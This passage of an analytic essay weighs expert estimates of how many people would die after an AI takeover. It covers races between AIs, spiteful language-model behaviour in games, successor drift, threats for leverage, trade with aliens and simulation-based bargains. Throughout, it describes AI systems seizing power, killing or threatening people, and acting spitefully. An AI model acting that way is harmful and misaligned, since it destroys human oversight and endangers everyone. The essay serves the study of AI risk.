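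Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want subjects and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few citizens, yet indiscriminate killing still rarely helps them seize power. Killing can also backfire, because an AI that is gradually gaining control may need human allies and has reason not to provoke a stronger response. And killing 90% of people might improve its chances little more than killing 30% would.

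### A race between AIs

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all waited while making Earth safe for people, but an AI that waited alone would let its rivals keep growing in the meantime.

Suppose two equally large AIs will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to the industry each has built, and that sparing people takes a five-year delay. If both wait, they lose about a billionth of the reachable galaxies between them. Now suppose only one waits, and their industry doubles every 25 years, roughly the pace of today's world economy. The AI that waits ends up with a fraction

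*f* = 2^(−delay / doubling time)

of its rival's industry, which is 0.87 in this case. Its share of the universe falls from 50% to 46.5%, so it loses 7% of what it would have had. In general, it loses (1 − *f*)/(1 + *f*).

AIs would probably grow much faster than today's economy, and then even a short delay would do as much damage.

| Delay | Industry doubles every | Loss if both wait | Loss to an AI that waits alone |
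|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 years | 1 part in a billion | 7% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 1 part in a billion | 94% |
| 1 month | 1 year | 1 part in 60 billion | 3% |
| 1 month | 1 week | 1 part in 60 billion | 91% |
| 1 day | 1 week | 1 part in 2 trillion | 5% |

In the last row, an AI would need to value human survival at 5% of its resources to wait alone for one day. Waiting alone might not save anyone, because the rival could still boil the oceans. An AI that cared about people would do better to agree on a joint delay, but it would have to trust its rival to keep the agreement.

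Self-interest may also override a model's concern for others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may show such concern when researchers measure it in isolation, yet put its own payoff first when the two conflict.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this danger would mostly end once one AI had won, and the winner could safely wait.

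### Successors, impatience and neglect

An AI that takes over will probably design other AIs to replace it. If each one has a 99% chance of passing on its concern for humans intact, that concern has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements. Competition could remove it faster. If caring AIs leave 5% fewer successors than indifferent ones in each generation, the ratio of caring to indifferent AIs halves in about 14 generations and falls to a billionth of its starting value in about 400.

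However, sparing Earth mostly requires one early delay. After that delay, a line of AIs that spared Earth could grow as fast as any other, so selection would not keep acting against it. The danger is greatest if many generations compete before any of them decides what to do with Earth. Caring more about humans would help mainly if it led an AI to check its successors' values carefully or to stop the competition.

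The more impatient an AI is, the more it must care about humans to spare them, even when it has no rivals. At the discount rate of 1% a year considered earlier, it would have to value human survival at about 0.08% of everything to accept a month's delay. If it valued everything half as much for each year it had to wait, the figure would be 5.6%.

Even if an AI cared enough to spare humans, it might neglect to do so. Greenblatt thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it slightly preferred human survival and never act on that preference. An AI that had just taken power from humans would find it hard to overlook them. But if its industry doubled in size every week, it might have only a few weeks to act before the damage to Earth became irreversible.

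Levin expects a rogue AI to be less rational than this. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into hallucination or a malicious persona. He thinks a superintelligence might do something similar and then kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

### How an AI could become spiteful

A wish to harm people can outweigh a wish to help them. If an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive but two billionths to see them dead, it will kill them even at a slight loss to itself. Greenblatt considers such motives unlikely. He guesses that they add about an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

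Language models sometimes behave spitefully in games. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that small models punished players more heavily the more those players had contributed to the group. The pattern was present in the first round, so retaliation can't explain it. It was weaker in a model with 14 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. A program converted the models' written answers into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

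*Outraged AI* (2025) let models wipe out the earnings of a player who had divided money unfairly, by giving up as many as nine of their own ten points. It found that emotion influenced the models' choices more than the points they would lose. Punishing unfairness isn't necessarily spiteful, but an agent that gives little weight to what it loses by punishing could do a lot of harm if it misjudged who deserved it.

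The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent powerful AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, has studied how spite could arise. In that work, Macé and colleagues describe four possibilities.

The first is that spite makes threats believable. If other agents think an AI will accept heavy losses to hurt them, they may give in to its demands, so training could favor an AI that actually wants to hurt them.

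Training can also reward harm directly. Suppose developers keep whichever of two agents scores higher. Taking a point from its rival then helps an agent as much as gaining one, so training rewards an agent that puts a weight of −1 on its rival's score in Levine's formula.

An AI might instead copy spite from people. Macé and colleagues consider unconditional spite rare in humans, which fits the low rates of costless harm in one-sided experiments. But they think the desire for revenge is universal.

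Finally, an agent might learn a useful behavior in training that becomes cruel in other situations. For example, it might learn to threaten endless punishment for cheating. If the threat works, nobody cheats, so the agent never carries it out and training never corrects how harsh the punishment is.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own results instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefiting others, and removing vengeful examples from the training data. They also propose searching for situations that provoke spite and penalizing it there. Developers would still want an AI to sometimes punish cheating, so they would need tests that distinguish deterrence from cruelty.

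It is also unclear whether these changes would last. They would matter most if developers failed to give an AI the values they wanted, but then they might not control its spitefulness either. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. It could backfire if an AI that shared human values seemed easier to exploit and rivals offered it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often couldn't tell how spiteful the AI was.

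The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies personas, bundles of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. Training on one trait can bring out others, so developers might be able to prevent cruelty without finding and correcting every cruel act. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that if AIs end up with the wrong goals, it would be better for them to be indifferent than malicious. An indifferent AI might kill everyone as a side effect, but a sadistic one could keep people alive to make them suffer. In 2026, the Center decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

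An AI without any spite might still threaten and harm people to win concessions from another powerful agent that cares about them. Greenblatt notes that this could lead to outcomes worse than death. The AI would refuse to carry out such a threat only if it valued people's welfare more than whatever it expected to gain. The Center also works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. These could make threats and conflicts less destructive even between AIs that care nothing for each other.

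### Trade with aliens

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if someone else offered it something in return. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how much of his case for a small motivation to keep humans alive came from this kind of trade, he guessed 60%, and attributed the other 40% to the AI's own kindness.

The simplest buyer would be an alien civilization that the AI met as it spread through space. The AI wouldn't have to be certain of a sale. If it saw a 1% chance of meeting aliens who would pay the equivalent of a ten-millionth of the AI's resources for living humans, the expected payment would be a billionth of those resources.

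Soares accepts that an AI might sell humans to aliens, but expects it to do so by storing scans of their brains. The people would die, and copies of them, possibly altered by the aliens, might wake up in an alien zoo billions of years later. He also thinks Greenblatt is too confident about such a specific outcome.

Greenblatt replies that running a stored mind takes so few resources that an AI with any reason to run it probably would. He also thinks rounding people up to scan them would delay an AI about as much as moving them into shelters, so scanning would save little time. But a buyer who would accept a scan gives the AI no reason to preserve anyone's body, and Greenblatt counts unwanted uploading as death.

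A commenter on Redwood Research's notes gave about a 5% to 10% chance that trade with aliens gives an AI reason to spare people. The commenter doubts that enough aliens would want humans in particular. The aliens would have to be sad that humans no longer existed, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

### Bargains without contact

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agents can trade without communicating, which is called acausal trade. Suppose an AI wants paperclips, and a civilization too far away to exchange signals with it wants humans to survive. Each can work out how the other would reason. If the civilization will make paperclips only when AIs like this one spare their makers, the AI can increase the number of paperclips in the universe by sparing humans, even though it will never see the extra paperclips.

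In a looser version, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It helps with their goals because its helping is evidence that they will help with its goals.

The buyers could even be humans. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches. People in a branch where AI went well might trade resources to save people in a branch where it didn't.

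Soares has several objections. An AI that reasons in this way isn't generous, he says, and will spare people only if it expects to get more of what it wants. The people who survive may also have too little to offer. A 20% chance of success in our eyes doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches, since the outcome may already be almost settled and we may just not know which way. Soares imagines that success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each as likely as a coin landing heads. The successful branches would then have a total weight of

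(1/2)^75 ≈ 1 / (4 × 10²²)

By Ord's figures, each branch has between 10²¹ and 10²³ reachable stars. If the survivors gave up everything they had, they could offer an AI in the failed branches the equivalent of about one star or less.

Soares adds that survivors wouldn't know whether to pay in paperclips, gold obelisks or something else, and might prefer to spend their resources on their own future. He also says evidential cooperation has seemed like nonsense to him whenever he has looked at it closely.

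### The possibility of being in a simulation

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a version of this bargain that doesn't require survivors to guess what an AI wants. If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, it could later simulate many civilizations that are about to build AI, and watch what each AI does if it takes over.

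To earn a reward, the AI would have to commit permanently to leaving humans free on Earth, and do so before it became smart enough to tell whether its world was real. The simulators would then give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people or stopped to investigate would get at most a computer to run on. An AI that took over our world couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, so it might spare us in the hope of getting the reward.

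Suppose sparing Earth costs an AI one planet if its world is real. If it thinks the chance of being in one of these simulations is *q*, it gains on average when

10 × *q* > 1 × (1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above about 9%.

Running more simulations would raise *q*, but each one would need its own reward. Suppose humanity succeeds in a fraction *s* of worlds and spends a share *B* of its resources on rewards in each of them. In the remaining worlds, an AI gives up a share *c* to spare people. If it values all resources equally, it gains overall when

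*s* × *B* > (1 − *s*) × *c*

Whether the bargain works doesn't depend on the number of simulations. Matolcsi allows that a year's delay could make an AI lose up to one part in a hundred million of what it could gain, if aliens are also claiming galaxies, and thinks people would readily offer up to one part in ten million. On those figures, the bargain works if humanity succeeds in more than about 9% of worlds. On Ord's lower estimate of the loss from delay, 0.2% would be enough. At the odds Soares imagines, the bargain would fail completely.

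An AI that mainly wanted to survive would be much easier to reward, since keeping one computer running takes almost no resources. More simulations would then help, because each one would make the AI more cautious while using few extra resources.

Soares argues that simulators needn't reward an AI for kindness, even if our world is a simulation. Matolcsi replies that the successful descendants of people like us are among the most obvious candidates for simulating this period of history. That makes them more likely than a random simulator, but for the proposal to work, they would also have to keep their promise, and the AI would have to give up a real planet because of an abstract argument. Matolcsi accepts that some AIs might refuse, and that the proposal wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons on a country if this improved its chance of taking over. Like slight care, the prospect of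 a reward mostly protects people from an AI that has already taken over.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt combines most of these possibilities into a single estimate. All his figures assume that an AI takeover has happened.

| Step | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motivation isn't enough | 20% |
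| A small motivation exists and is enough | about 70% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25%, including 15% for extinction |
| Hostile motives kill many people | 8%, including 4% for extinction |
| Share of people killed by the takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% on average, with a 5% chance of extinction |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | about 25% |
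| Share of people who die, on average | about 50% |

The third row is 85% times 80%, or 68%. Greenblatt then allows for AIs that care a lot, which lowers the 20% to about 15%, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

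### Why the estimates differ

Christiano also estimates about 50%, but for the chance that a takeover kills billions of people, whereas Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people who die. More than half of Greenblatt's extinction risk comes from industrial expansion by AIs that care too little, whereas Christiano thinks conflict, a violent takeover and an unusual preference are each more likely to kill humanity than complete indifference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a more recent warning from Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment becomes more robust, and wrote that "most people could die" if that happened.

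The commenter who doubted that aliens would want humans put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10% to 15%, counting trade as a possible source. This person gave about 1% to an AI caring because of its training, since developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too. A bargain with humans in other quantum branches also got about 1%.

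The table changes only the first number in Greenblatt's calculation, to show how much the result depends on it. It keeps his 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough and leaves out his later adjustments.

| Chance of a small motivation | Where the figure comes from | Exists and is enough | Missing or not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Greenblatt, with care and trade combined | 68% | 32% |
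| 50% | Greenblatt's rough figure, in a reply to a commenter, for the AI's own kindness | 40% | 60% |
| 12.5% | Middle of the commenter's range | 10% | 90% |

The gap between the first two rows depends on trade. If an AI has a 50% chance of caring by itself, outside payment would have to supply a motive in about 70% of the remaining cases to reach 85%. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's view of AI kindness but rejects the argument from trade, as Soares largely does, should be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. The other input, the chance that a small motivation isn't enough, matters less. With the first number at 85%, doubling that chance from 20% to 40% raises the last column from 32% to 49%.

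Levin disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about whether a takeover could kill a large fraction of people and leave the rest alive. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of only a tiny group surviving in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

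The 89% fits his other figures if all the outcomes with few deaths are ones in which AI never takes over. If about half of people die in the middle group, then

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

So although Levin thinks superintelligence will probably kill few people, he is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about what happens after a takeover.

His main reason is that people would fight rather than wait quietly for the oceans to boil, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks billions would die and the rest survive only if the AI cared just enough to avoid killing everyone but too little to avoid killing billions. He also argues that defenses tend to hold until they suddenly collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

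The comparison with airliners is weak, because disasters that strike whole populations often kill an intermediate share. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, but it applies mostly to an AI that people could still threaten. If Christiano is right that a powerful AI could guard against humans with less than a trillionth of its resources, such an AI could stop a rebellion without killing everyone, and even slight care for humans might lead it to do so.

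Greenblatt and Levin agree that these differences shouldn't much affect what people do now. Both think a takeover would be a catastrophe worth preventing, whether it killed a quarter of humanity or nearly all of it.
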